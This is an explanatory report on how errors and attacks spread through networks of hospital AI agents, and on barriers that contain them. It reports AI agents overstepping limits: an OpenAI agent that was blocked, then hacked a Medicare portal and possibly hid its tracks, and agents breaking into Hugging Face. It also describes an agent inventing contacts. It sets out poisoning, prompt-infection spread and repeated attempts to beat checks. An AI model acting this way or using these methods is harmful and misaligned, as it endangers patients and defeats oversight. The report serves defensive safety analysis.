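In one of the low-confidence scenarios, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to attend appointments over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. An AI scribe records their words accurately, and the hospital later uses the notes to train other AI systems, which learn a false pattern. Abtahi puts the payments at $20,000 to $200,000. But hundreds of people would have to keep the scheme secret, and the analysis found no precedent for such an attack.

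In one scenario, rated medium confidence, an attacker poisons a model at its supplier, which could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once. An attack on one agent can also spread to another through training data. *A Survey on Agentic Security* describes an experiment in which prompt injection corrupted a "teacher" agent while researchers were recording its work. A "student" model trained on the recordings acquired the fault. Removing the planted text afterwards would not repair the student.

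Privacy rules can delay detection because a coordinated attack may become visible only when someone compares many patients' records. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, and the European Union's GDPR both allow some such analysis under certain conditions, for instance for health care operations or security. But Abtahi argues that most institutions avoid large searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules. Anti-discrimination laws also limit how far a hospital can treat patients as suspicious because of their pattern of visits. Abtahi describes these as practical hurdles, not absolute legal barriers, and does not measure the delay they cause.

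Federated learning makes inspection harder still. Each hospital trains a copy of a shared model on its own patients and sends only the changes in the model to a coordinator, which combines them. A compromised hospital can send changes that contain a hidden fault, which the combined model carries to every participant. The other hospitals can't examine the records behind those changes. The coordinator can discount changes that look unusual, but an attacker can keep harmful ones within the normal range. Abtahi reports an attack success rate of at least 60% in a simulation with one malicious participant. This figure is uncertain because the paper Abtahi cites for it is about instruction tuning, a different form of training.

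The hospital where poisoned data entered may be the best place to look for it. In one of Abtahi's scenarios, 50 institutions contribute 20,000 examples each, and one of them adds 250 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples make up 0.025% of the combined data but just over 1% of that institution's own. If the attacker is a single employee, honest colleagues there can inspect the records directly, which nobody else in the project can do.

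### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

In 2024, Lee and Tiwari used the term "prompt infection" for planted instructions that make each agent pass them on to the next. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such instructions could also come from another organisation's agent, and the receiving organisation could then neither see nor control the route they took.

Two studies from 2026 tested this kind of spread on newer models, with different results. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent an idea to spread among five others working on a shared programming project. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents based on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those based on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread more easily.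 If the first agent could contact only one other, the idea seldom spread further. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune, and the researchers concluded that the risk was real but limited for now.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found much wider spread through shared files. Each simulated assistant served one person, had a private memory, and read or wrote files only when its user asked. The assistants could not message one another. The researchers planted text in one file, giving the assistants a goal to adopt, such as promoting a product or repeatedly running the attacker's software. An assistant that read the file could store the goal in its memory and later write it into another file, where someone else's assistant could read it. The extent of the spread varied little between the six settings tested, one of which was healthcare operations.

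| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Runs in which an infected assistant's file infected another assistant | Probability of adopting the goal after reading an infected file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 100% |

The last column is close to an adoption rate, but it measures what an assistant stored rather than what it produced. Infected assistants left the goal out of many of the files they wrote, which slowed the spread.

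In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three infected files, the goal reached 60% to 80% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 77% with each of the other models. A few widely read files led to many of the infections. In one run, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 of up to 60 time steps, and 22 of the run's 30 infections traced back to it. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended the outbreak, because the assistant could read the file again. In a hospital, such a file might be a treatment protocol or a patient summary that many agents consult.

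The attack relied on an outside service, run by the attacker, that a hospital can block. The planted text included an instruction to send each new file to this service, which restored any lost wording. Without the service, the text deteriorated with each hand-off. The assistants' software allowed them to contact any public website and did not screen what they stored. Limiting them to approved addresses would stop this version of the attack. A classifier that screened entries before they reached memory caught every infected entry from the main attack but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. The attacker's service may explain much of why the results differ from those of Papadopoulos and colleagues, whose agents passed on ideas only through their own messages and files.

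The attack also cost more to develop against stronger models. The researchers needed 4,002 development runs to find text that spread reliably with GPT-5.6 Luna. With Grok 4.6, they stopped after 571 runs because of the cost. At that point, the planted text was reaching a second assistant in only about a fifth of tests. They caution that this doesn't mean Grok 4.6 is immune, since GPT-5.6 Luna had looked similarly resistant at a comparable stage.

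## How accidental and deliberate errors differ

In the fracture network, agents B and C would treat the label "simple" the same way whether it came from a misread X-ray or an attack. Athni therefore discusses accidental and adversarial errors together and recommends much the same safeguards for both. But an attacker chooses the error and can try a different one if a check blocks it, so a safeguard that works against accidents may fail against an attack.

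### Five points of comparison

The table compares a typical accident with a typical attack. The last column gives accidents that break the pattern.

| | Accidental error | Deliberate error | Accidents that look deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Mostly in difficult or unusual cases | Where the attacker has access and something to gain | A confusing form causes errors in only one clinic |
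| Independence | Partly independent | The attacker can make many agents fail together | Several agents read the same poor X-ray |
| Direction | Often scattered | Towards the attacker's chosen answer | A faulty scale always reads 5 kg too high |
| Adaptation | Does not respond to a new check | The attacker can try again in another form | Staff find ways round a check that slows them down |
| Time hidden | Until someone compares it with other evidence | Until a trigger appears or concealment fails | An omitted allergy goes unnoticed for years |

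The direction of errors matters because errors in different directions can cancel out in a vote or an average. In the dermatology experiment, planted text pushed the image search towards the text's meaning, while blur had no such effect.

The clearest difference between deliberate and accidental errors is that attackers adapt. If a hospital adds a check that blocks an attacker's note, the attacker can rewrite the note to try to get past it. A scribe that mishears "ibuprofen" does not change its error in response to the check. Rewriting made attacks far more successful against the defence that Sakib and colleagues built.

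The evidence is weakest on how long errors stay hidden. Abtahi's figure for poisoned training data is only an expert estimate, and there is no comparable figure for accidental errors. An omission can stay hidden without the effort an attacker may put into concealing an error.

### Why an estimate for accidents fails under attack

Suppose a hospital has two independent checks on medication orders, and each misses 10% of errors. Together they miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so about 100 out of 10,000 accidental errors would get past both.

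This 1% is an average over errors that occur by accident, but an attacker can choose which error to introduce. If the attacker finds one wrong order that passes both checks, and the checks always treat that order the same way, the combined miss rate for that order is 100%.

Finding one may not take long. Suppose each new version of a false order has a 1% chance of passing both checks, and the attacker can see the result. The probability that at least one of n versions passes is

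1 − 0.99^n

If two independent checks each miss 10% of errors, an attacker who submits different versions of an error has a 50% chance of getting at least one past both checks after 69 versions, and a 90% chance after 230. A third such check would cut the share of accidental errors that get through from 1% to 0.1%. The attacker would then need 693 versions for a 50% chance, ten times as many, but someone using a language model could still write them. An attacker who learned from each failure would need fewer. Limiting the number of attempts may therefore help more than adding another check. With two checks and only five attempts, the attacker's chance is 4.9%.

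The hospital might not notice the problem in its own figures. If 1 error in 1,000 is an attack that passes both checks, the overall miss rate rises only from 1% to about 1.1%, even though the checks stop none of the attacks. The 1% is still a fair estimate for accidental errors, but for attacks the hospital needs to know how much access, how many attempts and how much knowledge of the checks an attacker would need to get one error through.

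### Outvoting a wrong answer and agreeing despite a liar

Engineers who build distributed systems, in which several computers work together, have distinguished between these kinds of fault for more than forty years. If up to f computers may give wrong answers and a trusted counter collects one answer from every computer, 2f + 1 computers are enough, because f + 1 right answers outvote f wrong ones. For example, a system needs three computers to outvote one faulty one.

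The problem is harder when there is no trusted counter and a faulty computer can send different messages to different recipients. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that, with f faulty computers, the sound ones can guarantee agreement only if there are at least 3f + 1 computers in total, so tolerating one faulty computer now requires four. The result assumes that messages arrive reliably, that recipients know who sent them, and that nobody uses digital signatures. The same researchers later called this the Byzantine generals problem, and engineers call such faults Byzantine.

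A version of the fracture network shows why three agents are not enough. Agent A sends its label to B and C, which then compare what they received. B has received "simple", but C reports receiving "complex". B can't tell whether C's report is false or A sent conflicting labels, because B receives the same messages in both cases. B has to use "simple" in case A is sound, and by the same reasoning C has to use "complex". If A did send conflicting labels, the two sound agents, B and C, end up using different ones.

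A fourth agent, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another which label A sent them, and each takes the majority. If A sent "simple" to B and C but "complex" to D, all three count the same two-to-one majority for "simple". If C is the liar, B and D each receive A's true label twice, directly from A and again from each other, so they outvote C. Unforgeable signatures would remove the need for a fourth agent, because B and C could see two contradictory labels signed by A.

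The proof allows the faulty computers to do anything, including cooperate, but it assumes that no more than f are faulty. It therefore doesn't guarantee that four language agents can tolerate one attacker, because correlated errors can easily push the number of faulty agents above f. Seven agents, for example, should tolerate two faults. If each agent is wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, more than two are wrong in 2.6% of cases. If half of each agent's errors have a common cause, the figure rises to 5.4%. An attacker who controls none of the agents can still make all seven faulty at once by planting a note that convinces them all.

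The proof also assumes that sound computers follow a fixed procedure, but a language agent can change its answer because another agent's message persuaded it. An agent reading a shared record may not know who wrote an entry. The agents can also agree on a wrong answer. If A honestly misreads the X-ray, the procedure ensures only that B, C and D use the same wrong label, and a signature would prove only that A sent it.

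### Errors that fit neither category

An accidental error can act much like planted text. For example, a doctor might write "Stop the blood thinner until after surgery" in a note before an operation. If staff keep copying the sentence into new notes after the operation, a medication agent could read it weeks later as a current instruction. The sentence is a confident judgement in a record that every agent reads, and it pushes them all towards one decision. The copies could also look like agreement between several doctors.

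A filter for planted instructions might miss the sentence because it reads like an ordinary clinical note. The defence by Sakib and colleagues would have a better chance because it checks whether the patient's findings support a judgement, whoever wrote it. If the record includes the date of the operation, the checking model has a reason to remove the sentence. Once staff have deleted every copy, nobody will reword the sentence and put it back, as an attacker might.

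A careless insider may have the same access as an attacker but doesn't intend harm. Bettelheim describes a 2024 case in which an AI meeting agent from the company Otter joined a meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. This was a privacy breach rather than a clinical error, but a security team that saw only the recording and the emails could reasonably have suspected theft.

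Insiders can also adapt to a check without meaning to hurt anyone. If an agent rejects orders that lack a recent weight, a hurried doctor may learn to re-enter last month's weight. The next agent would then calculate a dose from that outdated weight.

An agent can get round a block without help from an insider or attacker. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent did so on an Australian government website while researching medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. On 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to make the server run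 instructions sent through the public interface. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

When an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government health portal, no one reported a clinical error or an attacker. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the portal held only aggregated data on health care use and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. OpenAI called the incident unintentional, according to Jose's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

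Even so, the agent behaved like an attacker on most of the five points. It sought out the data, worked towards one goal and tried another route when a site blocked it. It also went undetected for almost two months. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs, and emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Bettelheim cites a claim by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that the agent appeared to try to cover its tracks. That would make the resemblance closer, but the claim is second-hand and unconfirmed.

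When designing a check, it therefore matters less whether the source of an error is malicious than whether it can search for a way past the check. An attacker can do this, and so can an agent with a goal and enough freedom to pursue it, but a misheard drug name involves no such search. For example, a hospital agent assigned to get an insurer's approval for a treatment might respond to a refusal by trying other diagnosis codes until the insurer accepts one. If it then saved that code to the patient's record, other agents would read a false diagnosis that no person had planted.

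The law may have a similar gap. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. A government review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. As described, the offence would not require intent.

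### Finding the origin after an event

The victim of an incident may be able to establish what happened but not who caused it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Hugging Face could describe the methods in detail and said they matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been predicting, but it did not know which language model was involved. Its first disclosure did not identify OpenAI as the source (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agent only after investigating.

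A hospital could face the same difficulty if the error came from another organisation's agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes between systems that one organisation governs, shared environments where several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A hospital can collect all the logs itself if it governs every agent. Otherwise, it may need other organisations to supply some of them.

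To tell an accident from an attack, investigators need the exact text or image that each agent received, the messages and tool calls that followed, the agents' memories, and the versions of the models and instructions in use at the time. They also need a record of who or what produced each statement and from which evidence. Athni recommends clear audit trails for every decision an autonomous agent makes.

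With these records, investigators can rerun the case several times with and without a suspect entry. If the wrong output appears only when the entry is present, the entry probably caused it, but the test can't show whether someone planted the entry deliberately. An unexplained login would suggest an attacker. The same odd wording in the records of unrelated patients would too, although a shared template could also explain the wording.

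Investigators also have to consider how rare attacks are. Suppose 1 error in 1,000 is deliberate, and a certain pattern is 50 times as likely in a deliberate error as in an accidental one. An error with this pattern then has odds of 50 to 999 of being deliberate, a probability of about 5%. An accident is still far more likely, but a 5% chance of an attack is too high to ignore.

Either kind of error can harm a patient, so staff cannot wait to learn whether an error was accidental or deliberate before they act. In both cases, they first stop agents from acting on the suspect statement, suspend any agent that may still be writing false entries, find the patients whose care may have relied on the statement, and ask clinicians to check them. Unless someone is in immediate danger, staff should save a copy of the record and the logs before changing anything, because overwriting a false entry may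 destroy the evidence of where it came from.

After an accident, staff can correct the fault, test the correction on similar cases and look for other patients exposed to the same conditions, such as everyone whose notes came from the same version of an AI scribe. After an attack, correcting the error is not enough, because the attacker may still have access and may have planted other errors that look different. Investigators have to preserve evidence, cut off the attacker's access and search for victims who may have nothing in common except that the attacker could reach them. They may also need to warn other hospitals that use the same supplier or documents, and limit what they tell staff about the search, because the attacker could be a staff member.

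Australia used both responses after the Medicare breach. The agency in charge of the portal confirmed the flaw and worked to fix it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government also began a forensic investigation with the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency. Officials looked at contacts with three other sites, including the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and the deputy prime minister said that the agent had accessed only public information there. However, Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the state's premier said an OpenAI agent had accessed a research database at the bureau. It is unclear whether the two statements refer to the same contact.

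OpenAI began monitoring its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Its strategy chief told a parliamentary committee that the monitoring had allowed the company to notify the New South Wales government of another unauthorised access within 48 hours.

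## How a network error reaches a patient

Whether an error harms a patient depends on how serious its consequences are, how many patients it affects, how long it goes unnoticed, whether staff can reverse it, and whether a barrier stops it in time. A wrong drug dose can kill within minutes, while the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian health portal went undetected for almost two months with no reported clinical error.

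Suppose one agent assigns a patient to the wrong bed, and another orders ten times the right dose of a drug.

| | Wrong bed | Tenfold dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually delay and inconvenience | Possibly death |
| Patients affected | The patient, and perhaps someone waiting for that bed | One patient, or everyone whose dose the agent calculates in the same faulty way |
| Time before discovery | Often minutes, because staff can see the patient | Perhaps not until symptoms appear |
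| Reversibility | Staff can move the patient | Staff can't take back the drug, though some drugs have antidotes |
| Barriers | Ward staff and the patient | Dose alerts, a pharmacist and a nurse |

If a bed-assignment error puts a patient who needs constant heart monitoring on a ward without monitors, staff may miss a fatal change in rhythm. So hospitals can't assume that an agent is low-risk just because its task is administrative.

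Some drugs leave almost no time to correct an error. *Looking for Meds in All the Wrong Places*, a case report on PSNet, the US government's patient safety website, describes a nurse who misread an order for 800 mg of phenytoin, a seizure drug, as 8,000 mg. The nurse took 32 vials from three dispensing machines, and the patient died several minutes after the infusion. Colleagues noticed the mistake only while responding to the emergency. An agent that checked orders every night would have found it only after the patient had died.

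A repeated error also reaches more patients the longer it goes undiscovered. Suppose a dosing agent converts the units of one drug wrongly in 20 orders a day, and the hospital's barriers stop 95% of the wrong orders. One patient a day then receives a wrong dose, so ten patients are affected if the fault is discovered after ten days.

### Why many missed diagnoses would have been harmless

Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, assessed how mistakes by IGUANA, an AI tool, would have affected patients. IGUANA sorts bowel biopsies into normal and abnormal, and its developers intend it to report the normal ones without a pathologist. On 5,054 slides from 2,080 patients, it classified 220 abnormal slides as normal, and 7.9% of patients had at least one such error.

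Doctors could review the full case for 129 of these patients. For 114 of them (88.4%), the error would have made no difference to their care. Ten would have suffered minimal harm, three minor harm, one moderate harm and one major harm. The most common protection, in 40 instances, was that the tool had found the disease in another biopsy from the same patient. In 39 instances, the missed abnormality was a low-risk polyp that needed no further action after removal.

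The researchers also judged that 57.1% of the missed slides would have caused some harm if each had been the patient's only slide. When they considered the patient's other biopsies, the figure was about 15% (27 of 177 slides). The comparison is approximate because the two sets of slides overlap but are not identical, but it suggests that much of the protection came from other evidence about the same patient. A downstream agent that received only one result would lack that evidence.

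This was a retrospective study of a single classifier at one British hospital trust, and its harm ratings are judgements about what would have happened. The ratings don't transfer to other tasks, because a missed polyp that a surgeon has already removed is very different from an overdose that a nurse is about to give.

### The clinician as a barrier

In many hospitals, the last check is a clinician who reviews the AI's output. Like an agent, the clinician may accept a wrong input. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, makes this more likely.

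A more accurate agent can lead to more errors reaching patients if people check its work less carefully. Suppose 2% of an agent's drafts contain a dangerous error and doctors catch nine out of ten. Two dangerous drafts in every 1,000 then get through. If a new version halves the error rate to 1%, but doctors come to trust it and catch only half, five in every 1,000 get through.

Automation bias can also coexist with good average results. Suppose doctors working alone are right in 80% of cases, then receive advice from an AI system that is right in 90%. They are now right 95% of the time when the advice is right, but only 40% of the time when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises to 89.5%, although the advice has made them much worse at the cases where the system fails.

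Research on human-AI teams mostly reports this kind of average benefit. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. About 86% reported positive results, but the review warns against reading this as an estimate of effectiveness, since many of the studies were done in controlled settings and relatively few measured effects on patients. Of 26 studies on treatment decisions, only four defined success by patients' clinical outcomes.

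The most direct test of automation bias is to give clinicians deliberately wrong advice and compare their decisions with those of clinicians who receive no advice. Asking clinicians how much they trust the system is much less informative, because a doctor can report moderate trust and still miss a wrong dose. Of the 57 studies in the review that explicitly measured trust, 41 relied mainly on self-reports.

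Explanations do not reliably solve the problem. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies that prominently featured explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of them, tools such as heatmaps and confidence scores made the AI easier to interpret and improved diagnostic accuracy. But 22 found that the format mattered, because some explanations added to users' mental workload or led them to infer unjustified certainty and rely too heavily on the AI.

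Clinicians' edits also don't reliably show how good a draft was. In the 2025 study *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised accounts of 100 hospital stays to meet a quality standard. They changed an average of 31.5% of the text in the AI-written accounts and 44.8% in the physician-written ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the AI's accounts were better, but they also found more confabulations, or invented statements, in them. Correcting an invented diagnosis in a fluent text may take very little editing, but someone has to notice it first.

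Warnings can fail because clinicians see too many of them. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) cites a study in which primary care clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs received more than 100 alerts a day. Clinicians generally override most warnings about drug orders, even critical ones, and are often right to, because most of these warnings have no clinical importance. At one institution, clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years. According to PSNet, almost all overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of warnings about a patient's kidney function or age were not.

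### The antibiotic overdose at UCSF

In 2013, a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital gave a 16-year-old boy 39 antibiotic pills instead of one. Robert Wachter, a senior physician there, confirmed this in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015). The hospital had no AI agents at the time, but the error passed through ordering software, a pharmacy robot and several human checks, much as an error could pass between agents. Most published accounts draw on Wachter's book about the case, *The Digital Doctor*, so they are not independent confirmation.

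The boy, Pablo Garcia, had a rare genetic disease and was in hospital for a colonoscopy. He regularly took Septra, a common antibiotic. Salber reports in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* that a pharmacist asked the resident, a doctor in training, to correct the order to 160 mg. The resident typed 160, meaning the total dose, but the software recorded 160 mg per kilogram of body weight.

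The arithmetic fits this explanation. If one pill is 160 mg, then 160 mg/kg is one pill per kilogram. The order came to 38.5 pills, so the boy must have weighed about 38.5 kg. (The nurse gave 39 pills, which is why accounts differ on the number.)

Accounts also differ on why the software used the wrong unit. Salber writes that it defaulted to the last unit used. EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, reports that mg/kg was the default for children under 40 kg. The boy's apparent weight fits EyeWorld's explanation but does not exclude Salber's. EyeWorld also reports that the pharmacist made the wrong entry, though it agrees that the physician signed the order.

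An alert appeared after the doctor signed the order. She had many other tasks and assumed it was another irrelevant warning, so she dismissed it. Her colleagues had advised her to ignore the alerts, according to PSNet. The signed order then went back to the pharmacy.

*The downsides of automating health care* (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015), a surgeon's pseudonymous summary of the hospital's investigation, describes the pharmacy as busy and prone to distractions. A robot then prepared the pills exactly as ordered. When the system opened, UCSF (2011) had described how computers received orders electronically and robots picked, packaged and dispensed the individual doses.

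The nurse, Brooke Levitt, was working on an unfamiliar ward. EyeWorld reports that she had only given this antibiotic as a liquid or through a vein. The number of pills worried her, but the head nurse was busy, and when Levitt scanned the barcode on the first pill, the system confirmed a dose of 39 pills. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. The boy might have objected, but his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

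The boy later complained of anxiety, mild confusion and severe tingling, and staff discovered the mistake, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but survived.

Safety specialists often compare barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, and a patient is harmed when the holes line up, as PSNet's *Multiple Levels Involved in Prescribing the Wrong Medication* explains. At UCSF, the barcode system only checked that the pills matched the order, so it was bound to approve the overdose that the boy's order contained. This failure weakened the next barrier, because the approval reassured a nurse who had correctly suspected a problem. Wachter told GBH that people defer to technology because they are "so used to it being righter than we are".

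An absurd quantity gives people a chance to notice an error, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Skeptical Scalpel thinks a human pharmacist counting out 38½ pills would probably have questioned the order. That is plausible, though the nurse in the phenytoin case collected 32 vials by hand without stopping. The case also doesn't show that paper was safer, and Wachter considers patients far safer with computers than without them.

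### What the Stanford pilot measured

Omissions, which are harder to notice than a wrong dose, were the most common errors in a recent trial of AI-written summaries.

*Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes of AI-Generated Hospital Course Summaries*, published in JAMA Network Open, describes a pilot on one Stanford hospital unit from August to October 2025. Each night, an agentic system called MedAgentBrief, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted a summary of each patient's stay from the admission history and daily notes. Physicians received the drafts by email and could use or ignore them. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that 11 physicians took part and that the system checked its drafts against the notes and added citations to reduce hallucinations.

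The system produced 1,274 summaries covering 384 discharges, and physicians used its text in 219 discharges (57%). They gave feedback on 100 summaries.

| Physicians' assessment | Share of the 100 summaries |
|---|---|
| Contained an omission | 25% |
| Contained an inaccuracy | 20% |
| Contained a hallucination | 2% |
| No potential for harm if unedited | 88% |
| Likely to cause moderate harm if unedited | 1% |
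| Likely to cause severe harm if unedited | 0% |

Two independent investigators reviewed the summary with the moderate rating and decided it posed no risk. The physicians' burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4, but the pilot had no control group, so something else could have caused the change.

The 88% safety result is encouraging but less certain than it looks. Physicians left the AI's text out of 43% of discharges, but 88 of the 100 reviews were of summaries they had used. If they tended to reject the worst drafts, the reviewed sample would look safer than the full set. The sample was also too small to rule out rare, serious errors. Even in a random sample of 100, a system that wrote severely harmful summaries 3% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of producing none. A conference abstract about the system, *MedAgentBrief*, lists the small sample, single site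 and relatively mild illnesses as limitations.

The omissions mostly concerned plans for stable chronic conditions, uncertainty about the diagnosis, and details that deserved more emphasis. According to the study, physicians could identify the omissions during review, and the omissions did not change immediate decisions. But these physicians knew the patients. If the notes say "probably pneumonia, but a blood clot in the lung is possible" and the summary says only "pneumonia", the treating doctor may remember the possible clot. An agent that arranges follow-up from the summary cannot tell that anything is missing unless it reads the original notes or asks the doctor.

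The risk also depends on the task. In *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting*, the same agent wrote discharge summaries for an emergency department and assessments of patients before anaesthesia. Two raters judged the effect of 100 anaesthesia drafts on decision-making, and 34.5% of their ratings were positive, 49% indicated no effect and 16.5% were negative. The discharge summaries received higher safety scores than the anaesthesia drafts. A hospital that approved the agent based on its discharge summaries could therefore underestimate the risk of using it for anaesthesia assessments.

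### How an error in the record becomes evidence

Once an error enters the patient record, a later reader may treat it as fact. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a patient whose home medication list gave her dose of digoxin, a heart drug, as 0.0625, without a unit. By the time she reached a rehabilitation centre, the recorded dose was ten times too high. The doctor there correctly converted the wrong dose to micrograms. A pharmacist overrode a warning that the dose exceeded the daily maximum, and a nurse copied it into the administration record. The patient received the overdose and died. No AI was involved, but an AI agent that converts units perfectly would also have passed on the wrong dose.

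An invented explanation can be just as misleading. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, describes an AI summary that attributed an increase in diabetes medication to "worsening control". In fact, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done. An agent that later read only the summary could treat the supposed deterioration as a reason to increase the dose again.

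Copying an error makes it look better supported. Salber notes that copy-and-paste in record systems lets wrong information spread from note to note. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having a certain disease, or odds of 1 to 9. A note naming the disease triples the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If two later notes copy the first, they add no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 25%. An agent that counted them as independent would triple the odds twice more, to 27 to 9, a probability of 75%.

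Correcting the original note may not correct its copies or the decisions that staff and agents have already based on them. To find those copies and decisions, a hospital needs a record of where each statement came from, known as its provenance.

### When hospitals retrain agents on the record

An error can outlast the patient's stay if the hospital uses the record to train new agents. Suppose an AI scribe has entered the wrong drug in 5% of notes, and the hospital trains a new agent on those notes. If the new agent learns to reproduce the errors, it will score 100% when the hospital tests it against the same notes. An agent that named the right drug every time would score only 95%, so the hospital would choose the worse agent.

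Retraining can also cause problems when every entry in the record is correct. For example, an agent might warn staff about patients with a certain pattern of test results. Half of these patients would deteriorate without extra care, but only a tenth do because staff respond to the warnings. The record therefore shows a risk of 10%, and an agent retrained on it may stop issuing the warnings. Patients would then lose the extra care, and their risk would return to 50%.

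This problem predates AI agents. In 2023, Vaid and colleagues simulated predictive models that affect one another through patients' care and found that this could make the models less accurate. In a network, one agent's warning can change the data that several others learn from, even if the agents never exchange a message. To retrain them safely, the hospital would need to record which patients received extra care because of a warning and estimate what would have happened to them without that care, for instance by comparing them with similar patients treated before the agent was introduced.

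### Evidence of injuries from AI networks

The UCSF overdose is a documented injury, but it involved no AI agents. Simulations and benchmarks of agent networks cannot document an injury because their outputs do not reach real patients. The Stanford pilot did involve real patients, but it mainly measured how physicians judged the possible harm from unedited drafts, not injuries. These studies therefore do not show whether a chain of AI agents has already injured someone.

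A search of incident reports could miss such a case, because about half of patient safety events and harms go unreported, according to US government data cited in TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026). ECRI, a patient safety organisation, blames complicated reporting systems and staff's fear of speaking up.

A report may also not identify the cause. Whoever first reported the UCSF overdose could have written only that a nurse gave too many pills, and it took an investigation to show how the ordering software had contributed. With a network of agents, the person filing the report may see only the last agent's output or not know that any agent was involved.

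Suppose half of all injuries caused by AI networks are reported, and one report in ten correctly identifies the network as the cause. Each injury then has a 5% chance of being recognised as caused by a network. After 20 such injuries, there would still be a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that nobody had recognised the cause of any of them.

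## How to design a network that contains errors

A hospital has to put barriers in its network before patients are injured. It can't rely on injury reports to show where barriers are needed, because the reports may never identify the network as the cause. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) maps possible controls to every stage of an agent's work, from screening what it reads to restricting what it does.

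Designers can guard against an error first at the hand-off between agents, then with checks against the original evidence, then with limits on what agents may do, and finally with a person's approval. If the error gets past all of these, the hospital has to disconnect the faulty agent, carry on without it and trace everything the error has affected. Most of these designs come from general engineering guidance. The two medical studies below tested combinations of them, one in an application with invented patients and the other mainly on benchmarks.

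### Hand-offs that keep the evidence attached

In the medication example, the list agent receives only the word "nifedipine". A structured hand-off uses fixed fields instead of free text, so the next agent also receives the information it needs to judge the entry.

| Field | Entry in the medication example | Error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Source | AI scribe's draft, with a link to that moment in the recording | A misheard or invented drug |
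| Time | Date of the consultation | An out-of-date entry |
| Patient | Name, date of birth and record number | Another patient's data |
| Uncertainty | Drug name unclear in the recording | A guess that looks like a fact |
| Checked by | Nobody | A copy that looks like confirmation |

Fixed fields also make omissions visible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives a hypothetical example in which a chatbot passes on a contractor's flight request in a sentence. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. With a form, the fields for airport and cabin class would be empty, so the agent would stop and ask. Likewise, an empty allergy field could show that nobody had asked about allergies, rather than that the patient had none.

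The same report describes what can happen without a record of sources. In 2025, four agents in a public experiment called the AI Village were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching for the list, though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A label showing who had created the file, and from what, would have revealed that it was empty.

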